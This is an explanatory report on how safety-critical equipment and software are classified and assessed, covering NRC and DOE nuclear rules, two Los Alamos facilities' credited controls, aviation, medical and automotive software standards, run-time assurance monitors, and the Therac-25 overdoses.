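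The weak point in this argument is that the owner chooses which systems to assess. It must sort a whole system at a time, so it can't pick out single expensive valves. In its guideline, the Institute expects owners to choose systems by estimated benefit. Owners therefore have a reason to choose systems full of costly safety-related parts and to skip those whose parts would mostly move up, which would add duties and save nothing. A regulator that wanted the full safety benefit would require owners to assess both kinds.

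Critics also distrust the risk models. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, argued in 2000 that plants' risk assessments assumed far fewer mistakes by workers than operating experience showed. The tests with high human error rates address this concern only in part, because they use the top of the range that analysts consider plausible, and that whole range could be too low.

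### Part 53 and new reactors

On 25 March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, a voluntary set of licensing rules for new commercial reactors. Tison Campbell, a lawyer who used to work for the NRC, explains in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) that risk assessment is central to safety classification under Part 53, whereas it mostly supplements other analyses under the older rules. Applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, and show how the design and its procedures will protect the public. The NRC says owners do not have to demonstrate continuously that they meet these targets.

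The Code of Federal Regulations distinguishes safety-related equipment from equipment that is "non-safety-related but safety-significant". The second group, which resembles RISC-2, can have special requirements for design, installation and quality assurance. The idea that non-safety-related equipment may deserve extra care is therefore now part of the basic scheme for these reactors.

In a new design, the designer can put a pump in a lower safety class from the start if the risk assessment supports that. A reviewer has no earlier classification to compare this with, and a reactor with a new fuel or coolant has little operating history to check the failure rates against. The quality of the risk assessment therefore matters more than it does under section 50.69, where the equipment has decades of records. Under Part 53, the assessment is expected to cover new features like these, as well as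 external hazards and the effects of several reactor modules on one site.

### What the July 2026 proposal would change

The licensing overhaul that the NRC proposed on 1 July would add definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" to section 50.2 and focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks", according to Power Magazine. The definitions would change classification because the choice of design basis events determines which equipment is safety-related. If an accident is no longer one of those events, equipment needed only for that accident can lose its safety-related status.

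The NRC gives this link as its reason for the change. It says the current framework, written for conventional water-cooled reactors, doesn't clearly identify which parts of other designs need special treatment. Events outside the design basis could still lead to some requirements, graded by importance. The approach makes sense for a reactor that has no cooling water to lose. The risk is that the owner and the NRC will have to judge whether an accident is likely enough to be "credible" before anybody classifies the equipment that would stop it. DOE's standard for non-reactor sites avoids this problem for accidents that start inside a facility, because it allows no cut-off based on probability.

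The package also covers quality assurance and the control of design changes. During construction of Vogtle's two newest reactors, some changes that may not have been important to safety still needed NRC approval. The NRC would let owners make more such changes without an exemption.

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, says the proposal removes "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The NRC and the industry could save up to $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). That figure covers all 17 measures in the package, not just the classification changes. The NRC held three public meetings in early August, as *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reports, and took comments until the end of the month. Nieh expects the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

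### The Department of Energy's rewritten reactor orders

DOE also regulates some reactors. In May 2025 President Trump told it to approve at least three experimental reactors built by private companies, with the goal of starting them by 4 July 2026. DOE then rewrote its internal safety orders and shared them with the companies but not the public. The broadcaster NPR revealed the changes in January 2026 in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*. DOE had published the orders by late February, after a freedom of information request, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public*. NPR found that DOE had removed more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the original text.

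One cut directly affects credited equipment. The five objectives in DOE's general order, *Facility Safety* (2012), included a "cognizant system engineer" programme, which assigned a named engineer to look after each important safety system. *Facility Safety* (2025), the version for reactors and other facilities under DOE's nuclear energy office, lists the other four objectives but omits this one. NPR reports that DOE has dropped the requirement to assign an engineer to each critical safety system.

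Removing the engineer's role doesn't change any pump's safety class, but it removes the person best placed to notice that a credited pump is getting worse. Buncefield needed someone in that position to track its sticking gauge. A company may still appoint such an engineer or share the work among several people, and a small reactor with simple passive systems may need less of it. In any of these cases, DOE should require the company to say who will track each system's faults over time.

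The 2025 order keeps much of the old structure. Safety analyses must still identify safety class and safety significant equipment, and no single fault may disable an active safety class system. Powered ventilation is still the preferred way to confine radioactive material. But DOE must now decide on exemption requests within 14 days of receiving a substantially complete application, which leaves little time to check a complicated technical claim.

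*Authorization Pathway for Nuclear Facilities* (2025), the standard that describes the new approval process, makes a larger change. The company and DOE negotiate a "nuclear safety design agreement" for each project that defines the rules for classifying safety equipment. The agreement must also include an estimate of the worst potential dose, so the scale of the hazard still informs the choice. DOE says that early agreement makes requirements clear and avoids expensive redesign, which is a benefit for a reactor that no existing rule fits. But the company helps set the rules that determine its own duties, and two reactors with the same hazard could get different rules. DOE could reduce that risk by publishing the agreements and explaining the differences.

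DOE told NPR that cutting unnecessary regulation would increase innovation "without jeopardizing safety". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists accused it of "taking a wrecking ball" to the oversight system that has prevented another accident like Three Mile Island. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until Trump dismissed him in 2025, said the secrecy would not build public trust. His objection applies even if every technical change is sound, because outside engineers had no chance to find mistakes in the new orders before companies began designing to them.

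The first reactor in the programme, Antares Nuclear's Mark-0, has since sustained a chain reaction at Idaho National Laboratory. DOE says the test confirms the reactor can operate safely. But the test ran at zero power, producing almost no heat, so it gives little evidence about the systems that would cool the reactor at full power or after an accident.

On 5 August 2026 DOE extended much of this approach to all the nuclear facilities it authorises, including weapons sites, in a new version of *Facility Safety* (2026). In the list of purposes, a programme for controlling changes to equipment and its documents replaces the 2012 order's system engineer programme. The chapter on nuclear safety design no longer states a preference for powered ventilation. It also calls for multiple "controls", which can include rules, against a release, instead of the 2025 order's multiple "physical barriers".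 Contractors may now approve their own exemptions from industry codes, which the 2025 order left to DOE.

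## How two Los Alamos facilities chose their credited controls

At Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, DOE and its contractors recently rewrote the safety analyses for two facilities. The Plutonium Facility makes pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. Area G stores and repackages radioactive waste. At either facility, an accident with no working controls could give a neighbour a dose several times the 25 rem at which DOE requires safety class controls. At the Plutonium Facility, DOE gave up a planned safety class ventilation system and relies instead on the building, its sprinklers and computer models of how much plutonium would leak out. DOE relies only on rules for some serious accidents at Area G.

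Much of the public record comes from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent agency that Congress created in 1988. The board reviews safety analyses, investigates accidents, holds hearings and makes formal recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, but it only advises. DOE both owns and regulates the facilities, according to its report to Congress, *Department of Energy Activities Relating to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026).

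### The abandoned ventilation upgrade

A building can confine plutonium actively or passively. In active confinement, fans keep the pressure indoors below the pressure outside, so air leaks inward and leaves only through filters. Passive confinement relies on the walls, doors and filters with the fans off. Engineers usually prefer passive controls, but the board has argued since 2004 that passive confinement is weaker than active confinement, because a fire can push contaminated air out through cracks and open doors.

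In 2009 the board issued a formal recommendation about earthquakes at the Plutonium Facility. The safety analysis showed that an earthquake followed by a fire could expose the public to very large doses, even if the credited controls worked. DOE responded with a plan to upgrade part of the ventilation to safety class (DNFSB, 2025). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs weapons work, removed this upgrade from its construction project in 2016, but its senior managers told the board in February 2020 that the facility's future controls would include safety class ventilation. By 2021, officials were calling this a "goal" and had neither defined nor funded all the work, according to a staff report enclosed with Connery (2021). Hruby (2022), then head of NNSA, ended the commitment in a letter to the board in March 2022.

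DOE had dropped an upgrade without downgrading any existing safety class system. The ventilation was safety significant before and after the letter, and the passive confinement was already safety class and still is. The decision therefore did not allow anyone to stop a test or relax a repair deadline.

According to Hruby (2023), the upgrade would have required new actuators or a safety class air supply for about 50 dampers, a separate control system, and backup generators that would not all fail from a single fault. Much of the existing wiring runs through conduits from the 1970s. In 2015 the laboratory's contractor estimated the cost at up to $400 million.

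NNSA also argued that the upgrade would achieve little. It calculated that strengthened sprinklers would limit a neighbour's dose to about 7 rem after the worst earthquake in the analysis, compared with about 1 rem for safety class ventilation. On those figures, DOE would spend up to $400 million to avoid about 6 rem in a very rare accident. This is a strong argument if the 7 rem estimate is right, but the ventilation would be worth much more if the sprinklers underperformed or the calculation underestimated the dose.

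NNSA chose to replace the ventilation system's parts one at a time. By August 2025, workers had installed new fan drives and pressure sensors that should survive an earthquake, but funding problems had delayed some of the new fans and a replacement generator. The board's staff urged DOE to pursue these upgrades even though the safety analysis would not credit them.

### The leak path factor

The 7 rem dose depends mainly on the leak path factor (L in DOE's formula), the fraction of airborne material that escapes from the building. In the unmitigated analysis, L is 1 and a neighbour's calculated dose is 257 rem.

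Triad National Security, the contractor that runs the laboratory, submitted the new analysis in April 2024. It is the building's first analysis to credit the sprinklers as a safety class system. Earlier versions assumed the sprinklers would not survive the earthquake, but DOE has since strengthened the system and tested its pipes.

Triad credits the sprinklers with reducing the force that drives plutonium out of the building. A fire heats the air in a laboratory, and the hot air expands and carries plutonium into the corridor and then outdoors. The sprinklers open at about 74°C, within roughly three minutes of ignition, and cool the gas so that less of it escapes. In Triad's models, L ranges from 0.0156 to 0.0674 for different parts of the first floor. Together with the other credited controls, the sprinklers reduce the dose from 257 rem to about 7 rem.

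Seven rem is about 2.7 per cent of 257 rem. If the whole reduction came from the leak path factor, that factor would have to be about 3.6 times higher than calculated for the dose to reach 25 rem. The models can therefore be imprecise, as long as their error stays within that margin.

### Filter arithmetic and fire models

The board's staff compared this calculation with one for another plutonium building, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Its exhaust air passes through two stages of filters, which the analysis assumes to be 99.9 and 99.8 per cent efficient:

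L = (1 − 0.999) × (1 − 0.998) = 0.000002

A reviewer can check this calculation by hand. Multiplying the two figures assumes that no single event, such as a very hot fire, damages both stages, but even the first stage alone would give 0.001, well below any of the first-floor figures for Los Alamos. The calculation also assumes that the fans are running. If they might not be, Livermore's analysts set L back to 1. Los Alamos would have had to pay for fans, power and controls that keep working after an earthquake before it could use this simple calculation.

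Without credited fans, Triad's analysts need five stages of work to reach a dose:

1. Engineers walk through the rooms and record what could burn and where it is.
2. A fire model calculates how much heat that material would release.
3. The same model estimates when the sprinklers open and how far they cool the fire.
4. Two more programs calculate how much plutonium leaves the rooms and the building, allowing for the wind.
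5. A last program calculates how much reaches the nearest member of the public.

For each type of accident, the credited value of L comes from one arrangement of the building, with certain doors open and certain walls standing. Nobody can be sure of that arrangement after an earthquake, which the interior walls are not qualified to survive. When the board's staff raised this, the analysts ran extra cases and concluded that their chosen arrangement was worse than the ones the staff had suggested. They also pointed to other cautious assumptions, including that the plutonium is already airborne when the fire starts and that the gloveboxes do nothing to contain it. The staff acknowledged these arguments for the specific cases, but thought other arrangements with more leakage were still possible.

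The analysts had tested the wind model on a simple cube. Its predictions matched experiments on the front face and were within about 10 per cent on the important parts of the other faces. An error of that size is small compared with a factor of 3.6. But each program uses the previous program's output, and nobody had calculated how errors would build up from one program to the next.

A larger discrepancy came from an input unrelated to leakage, the fraction of dissolved plutonium that a fire would make airborne as particles small enough to inhale. Some of the building's plutonium is in solution. For heat source plutonium, the type used in power sources, the fraction is 0.002 if the solution boils and 0.00003 if it only gets hot. Triad used the lower figure for a fire after an earthquake, reasoning that the solution would spill before the fire reached it. The staff wanted Triad to use the worse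 case, in which the solution stays in its container and boils. That would raise the calculated release from these solutions about 67 times, though the effect on the total dose would depend on how much of the material was in solution.

### Desks, doors and water

Engineers base the size of the modeled fire on the material they found in the rooms. They group desks, chairs and other items into clusters and choose the cluster that would burn most fiercely. The calculated dose therefore depends on what people keep in the laboratories, and more furniture or paper could make a real fire larger than the modeled one.

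DOE's 2014 standard requires owners to protect such assumptions in proportion to their importance. The board's staff thought this assumption needed a specific administrative control, which is a credited rule. The draft had none and relied on the laboratory's general programme for combustible materials. The staff had often found combustible rubbish where it was not allowed.

Triad's analysts replied that the sprinklers would still work if the worst cluster were three times as large. They thought tripling the load would violate normal practice so grossly that no specific rule was needed to prevent it. This is a good answer to the concern that one pile might grow, but it doesn't cover fires in several places at once. The draft left those out even though an earthquake could damage electrical equipment throughout the building. A threefold margin would also make a rule easy to follow, because the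 laboratory could set the limit at twice the surveyed load and the limit would seldom interfere with work.

The staff also questioned how well the sprinklers would work. Analysts usually assume that sprinklers like these stop a fire from growing, but Triad assumed they would make it shrink, because the system was designed for rooms with much more to burn. The calculation did not account for water that pools on the floor or misses the fire. Triad had already modelled a fire with only half the water, and the staff suggested using cases like that to recalculate L.

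Some of the assumptions involve people. L depends partly on how quickly workers get out, because plutonium can escape through the open doors as they leave. Their speed depends on whether they can see, but the building's emergency lights had no credited safety function. After the board's staff pointed out the connection, the facility began installing lights that would survive the earthquake, and more than half were in place by August 2025.

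The sprinklers also share a water supply with ordinary buildings whose pipes might break in an earthquake. Until the laboratory finishes a separate supply for them, staff must go outside after an earthquake and close those buildings' valves by hand. The sprinklers are an engineered control, but they depend on staff following this rule, much as the padlocked switch at Buncefield depended on somebody following one.

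### Approval and DOE's own inspection

The board's staff concluded that the Plutonium Facility had adequate controls overall and that DOE's standards permit passive confinement. They preferred active confinement, which requires fewer assumptions, but objected mainly to the quality of the analysis. The board was harsher in its covering letter, describing some of the assumptions as impossible to verify technically.

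DOE's field office adopted almost half of the staff's comments for Triad to resolve, and Triad promised to improve its analysis of combustible material. The field office approved the new safety analysis, with conditions, in February 2026, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 20, 2026* (2026). Triad then had 60 days to submit a plan for implementing it.

DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending March 6, 2026* (2026) describes Triad's request to apply one part of the new analysis early. That part reduced the earthquake and inspection requirements for gloveboxes. ExchangeMonitor's *Los Alamos gets plutonium safety basis approved by NNSA, DNFSB says* (2026) reports that Triad was installing many new gloveboxes to increase production and expected the change to save a lot of effort. Unlike the ventilation decision, this change relaxed requirements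 on a credited control. The board's inspectors attributed the reduction to changes in the underlying requirements since the old analysis.

DOE's independent inspectors had examined the building between May and July 2025, while the older analysis was in force. They agreed that safety significant was the right grade for the ventilation, but in DOE's *Independent Assessment of Safety System Management at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2026), they called the strategy for controlling a release after an earthquake inadequate. The analysis assumed that all the fans would be off, but no credited control ensured that they would stop. If the exhaust fans failed while the supply fans kept blowing air in, more plutonium could leak out than the analysis allowed, so a failure in the safety significant ventilation could defeat the safety class confinement.

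The inspectors also found that the wind model left out nearby buildings, which could funnel the wind and increase leakage. The analysis assumed a single fire, though its own supporting calculation showed that several fires were only slightly less likely. Fires in several rooms could give a neighbour more than 25 rem even with the controls working. That conclusion does not necessarily apply to the new analysis, which credits the sprinklers after an earthquake. But the 2024 draft also left out simultaneous fires, so the field office needed that problem resolved before relying on the 7 rem figure.

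### Rules in place of equipment at Area G

Area G handles transuranic waste, which is contaminated with plutonium and similar elements, and is close to the public. Between January 2020 and March 2022 its contractor, N3B, declared 24 possible gaps in the old safety analysis. DOE let work continue under six temporary justifications, which added 49 controls, most of them administrative. DOE wanted a new analysis to replace the old one and its temporary additions, and approved one in November 2024.

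The analysis includes a fire involving sealed sources, which are capsules of radioactive material. With no controls, the fire could give a neighbour 188 rem. A staff report enclosed by Summers (2025), the board's acting chairman, describes three sets of rules that together reduce this to 18.2 rem. They limit:

- the storage of sealed sources alongside certain other waste;
- the amount of radioactivity in the sources;
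- the presence of petrol and diesel, so that spilled fuel cannot feed a fire.

The rules lower the dose about tenfold without any credited equipment, but only if people follow them. If somebody parks a diesel vehicle in the wrong place, the calculated dose of 18.2 rem no longer applies.

N3B analysed the facility as it stood, without planning any significant physical improvements. The board's staff thought analysts should instead work out which controls the hazards require before checking which ones already exist.

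In its safety analysis, N3B argued against adding sprinklers or confinement ventilation because they would need substantial design work and Area G's remaining life was too short to justify it. The staff rejected the argument about Area G's remaining life because the cleanup, including work on buried waste, could continue for the foreseeable future. DOE's reviewers then based their approval on different grounds. They could not substantiate that sprinklers would control this type of fire, and they considered the dose estimate cautious enough to accept without weighing cost or the site's remaining life. N3B also seemed to reject extra vehicle barriers because of their cost, but it told the staff that the wording in the analysis misrepresented its reasons.

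The staff and DOE's reviewers also disagreed about the 18.2 rem dose. DOE expects owners to explain their choice about safety class controls when a dose is between 5 and 25 rem, but the standard explicitly applies this only to unmitigated doses. The staff argued that a neighbour would receive the same dose either way, so DOE should explain why it had not added more controls. DOE's reviewers cited cautious assumptions, low accident frequencies and a lack of other available controls. The standard already recommends some of those assumptions, so it was unclear whether they could also justify not adding controls. The staff did confirm that the analyses of the accidents they discussed included some extra caution.

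The board praised DOE for completing the first defence safety analysis under a newer standard for transuranic waste. DOE's requirements do not forbid relying on rules, but the board's staff found that the analysis did not strictly follow DOE's hierarchy of controls or the process for departing from it. The board asked DOE for rigorous procedures and training now, and asked it to consider engineered systems when Area G takes on more hazardous work.

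DOE had planned to put the rules into effect in February 2025, but postponed this to give priority to venting and disposing of some tritium waste containers, and to fix problems it had found in the new analysis. It told N3B to submit a revised version by 31 March 2026. DOE's report to Congress sets the end of September 2026 as the target for putting it into effect. A drawback of the delay is that the old analysis and its temporary additions stay in force in the meantime.

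### A board without a quorum

The board sent both letters after losing its quorum. It has five seats but fell to two members in January 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Summers's term ended that October, eight days after the Plutonium Facility letter, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member. Shetty (2025) reports in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* that Summers had delegated some powers to the staff, including the power to require reports from DOE. The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, a coalition of campaign groups, warned that the board needs a quorum to issue formal recommendations and hold hearings.

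Those powers had mattered at the Plutonium Facility. DOE originally promised safety class ventilation there in response to a formal recommendation from the board, which also held public hearings on the building in 2017 and 2022. DOE still dropped the upgrade, but it had to give its reasons in public. The board asked for less in its 2025 letters. In the one about the Plutonium Facility, it requested a briefing within 12 months and yearly briefings after that, and in the one about Area G, it urged improvements without requiring a reply.

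### Protecting an assumption like a piece of equipment

An owner who credits a model or a rule instead of equipment should give the underlying assumptions the same protection that the equipment would have had. For the combustible material at Los Alamos, this would mean a written limit for each room, regular inspections and a set response when a room exceeds the limit. For Area G, the board's staff wanted DOE to check independently that N3B had implemented the rules.

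DOE has already asked for something similar at the Plutonium Facility, where it plans to bring in large amounts of heat source plutonium from Idaho for repackaging. The existing safety class controls could not bring the dose from some earthquake accidents low enough, so DOE headquarters had to specially accept the risk. In return, it expected closer surveillance of combustible material during this work. The board's staff suggested more rigorous controls on combustible material in the rest of the building too.

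An incident in May 2026 shows how credited status can help people catch a mistake. Workers replacing a fan at the Plutonium Facility fitted a blank flange, a solid cover plate, in a ventilation duct. This affected the safety class confinement boundary, but nobody told the operations centre. Operators noticed the omission the next day, took the steps that the operating limits required and declared a violation, as DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) records. Under the 2024 draft, doubling the furniture in a laboratory would have broken no specific limit of that kind, even though the calculated dose to the public depends on the amount of furniture as well as the confinement boundary.

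## How software is classified and kept apart from its safety backup

Regular tests keep a trip reliable by finding broken parts, but they help much less with software, whose faults are design mistakes present from the start. A program that passed a test last year will pass it again this year, and may still fail on an untested input. Standards for aircraft, medical devices and cars therefore grade software by the harm its failure could cause, and call for more careful development at higher grades. They also let a designer lower the grade of a complicated program by putting a separate safeguard around it.

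### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

NASA's Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long engineers would have to test a program before they could trust it with an aircraft. A program gives either the right or the wrong answer to any one input. But the inputs arrive unpredictably, so the failures do too, and engineers can treat them as random events with an average rate. Suppose the program may fail on no more than one in a billion flights of 10 hours each. The average time between failures must then be:

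10 hours ÷ 0.000000001 = 10,000,000,000 hours

That is about 1.14 million years. Testers would wait an average of 114,000 years for the first failure with ten copies running at once, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A real test would have to last longer, because one failure is too few to estimate a rate with any confidence.

Debugging doesn't solve the problem. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

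The benefit of running separately written versions of a program depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs, run once a second and vote on the answer. If they fail independently, the chance of a wrong majority in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to one in a hundred. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs did not fail independently, and Butler and Finelli show that a test could easily miss shared failures in more reliable programs. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and shared failures occur once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years has about a 92 per cent chance of finding no shared failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would expect the system to fail about 300 times less often than it does.

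Testing can demonstrate less demanding reliability targets. If a program passes about 3,000 realistic test demands without a failure, its owner can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails on no more than one demand in a thousand. The number of failure-free tests needed is roughly three divided by the claimed probability of failure. This holds only if the tests resemble real demands and nobody changes the program afterwards. The method works well for a simple shutdown program that acts once in several years, because engineers can run years' worth of demands in a few days, but not for a flight control program that takes in ten or more readings a second.

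Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only fairly modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that reliability can be measured in at least one useful case but probably not in all, so standards are unlikely to require it. An owner who only follows the standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce the risk.

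### Grades based on harm

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, published by the US aviation body RTCA. Its five levels run from A, for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe such as the loss of the aircraft, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. For 30 of the level A objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking. Tests at level C must run every statement in the program, while tests at level A must show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome.

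None of these objectives is a failure rate. An aircraft's safety analysis may require a catastrophic failure to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Level A shows that the developers took the greatest care the standard requires, but not that the software achieves this rate. Grading the work put into the software is a reasonable response to Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, but the software's reliability still has to be inferred from that work.

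IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has three classes. Class C is for software that could contribute to death or serious injury, class B for lesser injuries and class A for software that cannot cause unacceptable harm. The 2006 edition required manufacturers to assume a 100 per cent probability of software failure and then determine what harm would follow. This resembles the unmitigated analysis that DOE requires for nuclear facilities.

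In cars, ISO 26262 uses four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A up to D. Below them is "quality management" (QM), which means ordinary good practice. The level depends on three scores for each hazard: how severe the injuries would be (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm (1 to 3). The standard gives the levels in a table, but adding the scores produces the same results. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM.

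The third score gives credit for the driver's ability to avoid harm. If at least 99 per cent of drivers could normally avoid it, the score falls from 3 to 1 and the required level drops by two, even though nothing has been installed.

### What a separate safeguard buys

All three industries let designers relax the work on the main program if something else protects against its failure.

| Field | Grades, strictest first | How a separate safeguard lowers the grade |
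|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (DO-178C) | A to E | A monitor takes the high level, and the monitored program drops to the level for simply losing its function |
| Medical devices (IEC 62304) | C to A | The class reflects the risk left after safeguards outside the software |
| Cars (ISO 26262) | D to A, then QM | Two independent elements share one requirement, each at a lower level |

The aircraft rule makes sense when a wrong action is much more dangerous than no action. Suppose an automatic function could crash the aircraft by moving a control surface the wrong way, but losing the function would barely affect the crew. With a level A monitor that can switch it off, the function might need only level D. DO-178C sets three conditions: the monitor must have the level required for the function's worst failure, it must detect the function's dangerous failures, and the faults that cause those failures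 must not also disable the monitor.

The medical rule is looser about what counts as a safeguard. Since a 2015 amendment, manufacturers may count hardware, a separate software system or a health care procedure. A nurse's check of a dose could therefore help lower the class of the software that calculates the dose. That check is an administrative control, and its owner should have evidence that nurses carry it out on a busy ward.

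### A van door, worked through

ISO 26262 calls its version of the trade "decomposition". An invented example is a van with a motorised sliding door that must not open at speed. A passenger who fell out could die, so the severity score is 3. Passengers lean against the door for a few per cent of the driving time, so the exposure score is 3. The driver could do almost nothing about it, so the controllability score is also 3. The scores total 9, which puts the requirement at level C.

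The door's controller is a complicated program, with remote keys, obstacle detection and a phone app. Developing all of it to level C would be expensive. The designer therefore adds a small speed switch that cuts power to the door motor above 10 kilometres an hour. The standard allows two ways to divide a level C requirement:

- one element at level B and the other at level A;
- one element at level C and the other at QM.

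The designer picks the second, with the switch at level C and the controller at QM. These appear in the paperwork as C(C) and QM(C), with the original level in brackets because some duties still depend on it. The engineers must still combine the two parts and review the result to level C, and the limits on random hardware faults don't change.

This is valid only if each element can keep the door shut by itself and the two are sufficiently independent. The designer has to show that no shared cause could defeat both and that a failure in one could not spread to the other. If the controller and the switch both read the speed from the same message on the van's internal network, one false reading of zero would let the controller open the door and keep the switch from stopping it. The designer would then have to give the switch its own wheel sensor or develop both elements to level C. Two copies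 of the same program are not normally independent enough either, because they contain the same mistakes.

The letters are conventions. A level D requirement may be split into two level B requirements, but nobody has calculated that two level B programs fail together as rarely as one level D program fails alone. According to Butler and Finelli, nobody could check this by testing at the failure rates that matter. The designer has to argue from the system's structure, showing that the two elements have different sensors, power supplies, processors and methods.

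### A simple controller in charge of a complex one

In the mid-1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of the same idea, the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in a 2001 paper. A complex controller normally runs the system while a simple one stands by. A checker monitors the complex controller and hands control to the simple one when safety is at risk. Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as keeping the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complex one.

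Sorting a list is a simple example. A fast sorting program may be too complicated to prove correct, but checking that the list is in order and that no item is missing takes only a few lines of code. If the check fails, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts the list again. The output is then always right, however bad the fast program is, and the worst outcome is a delay.

Sha offered this as an alternative to writing many versions. A team with a fixed budget can write one program carefully or three less carefully. If the single program would fail on 1 per cent of inputs and each of the three on 3 per cent, a majority vote of the three would fail on about 0.26 per cent, but only if they failed independently. With harder problems and weaker programs, the vote can do worse than the single program. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo summarises Sha's conclusion that reliability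 depends less on diversity than on having a simple, dependable core for the critical functions.

The standards body ASTM turned the architecture into a practice for drones, which may also suit parts of crewed aircraft. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) calls it run-time assurance. It is meant for functions that nobody can certify in the usual way, including bought-in software with no development records and programs that learn from data. The complex function needs no such certification. The parts around it do, at a level that depends on how much harm the complex function could cause:

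- The input manager checks the incoming data and passes on only what it can vouch for.
- The safety monitor, a runtime monitor in the terms used here, watches the complex function, the aircraft or both.
- The switch connects exactly one source of commands at a time.
- The recovery function takes over and keeps the aircraft safe.

An automatic safety backup on US Air Force F-16s does not intervene until a collision with the ground is imminent, then takes over, pulls the aircraft away and hands back control. Here the complex function being backed up is the pilot, who has a licence but may be disoriented or unconscious.

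### When the switch has to happen

Designers using the ASTM practice define two limits. The outer limit is the edge of safety, and crossing it means the whole arrangement has failed. The inner limit triggers the monitor to act. The gap between them must be wide enough for the monitor to detect the problem, the switch to operate and the recovery function to take effect.

Suppose a drone must never fly lower than 30 metres. It is descending at v metres a second, the monitor and switch need t seconds to react, and the recovery function can slow the descent by a metres a second every second. The drone will drop this much further before it levels out:

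v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

At 5 metres a second, with a delay of half a second and a slowing rate of 2.5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 7.5 metres to stop, so the trigger must be at 37.5 metres or higher. At 10 metres a second it needs 25 metres, and a trigger fixed at 37.5 metres would be far too low. ASTM therefore requires designers to measure every delay, from the sensor's reading to the end of the recovery, and lets them use a trigger that changes with conditions. If the trigger is set too high, the recovery function will keep interrupting normal flights, so the designer has to choose an acceptable rate of false alarms.

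The backup must also be able to recover from any state the complex function leaves the system in. ASTM has designers map the conditions in which the monitor is certain to detect trouble and those in which the recovery function is certain to work. The protection covers only the overlap, so it doesn't cover a spin that the monitor can detect but the backup can't recover from. The operator may not use the system outside that overlap.

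### Where the arrangement breaks

This protection can fail if the monitor detects a danger too late or if the designers misjudge which response is safe. Stopping is safe for most factory machines, but an aircraft can't stop in flight. A drone that lands immediately when it loses its position is harmless over a field but could kill somebody over a motorway. The monitor also checks only for dangers that somebody specified, so an accident the designers never imagined may happen without exceeding any limit.

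Shared inputs are harder to spot. If the complex function and the monitor both take the drone's height from one altimeter, a false reading can send the drone towards the ground while the monitor detects no fault. ASTM requires checks on all data, for example by comparing independent measurements with what the aircraft could physically do, but a single sensor provides very little to compare.

The complex function's quality still matters, even if nobody has to certify it. Suppose the target is one accident in ten million hours, and the monitor and backup together fail on one demand in a thousand. The complex function may then cause a demand no more than once in 10,000 hours. Both figures are modest enough to test. For example, 30,000 flight hours without a demand would support the figure for the complex function, and 100 drones could fly those hours in 300 hours each. If the complex function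 caused a demand every hour, the same monitor and backup would allow an accident every thousand hours. ASTM therefore tells designers not to use the method as a substitute for a well-designed complex function.

The approach therefore replaces one untestable claim with two testable ones and a third, that the complex function and its backup won't fail together. Engineers can defend the third claim much better for a short program with its own sensors than for three large programs written from one specification.

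### Therac-25: interlocks removed

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died of their injuries. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents in a 1993 investigation.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger into a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it hit the patient directly. On the earlier Therac-20, separate circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. The manufacturer, AECL, left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, reusing some code from the older machines.

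AECL excluded software errors from its March 1983 safety analysis, reasoning that testing had reduced them and that software doesn't wear out. Software indeed doesn't wear out, but that is no reason to leave out design mistakes. AECL still put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion. A company manager later told users that the software had been used for 2,700 hours. Even with no failures, that would support a claimed failure rate no lower than about one in 900 hours.

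In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons and quickly corrected the entry. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program missed changes made in that time, so the machine delivered the wrong treatment while the screen showed the right one. The machine then reported an underdose because the beam had overwhelmed its dose sensors. In April, a second patient at the same hospital was injured in the same way.

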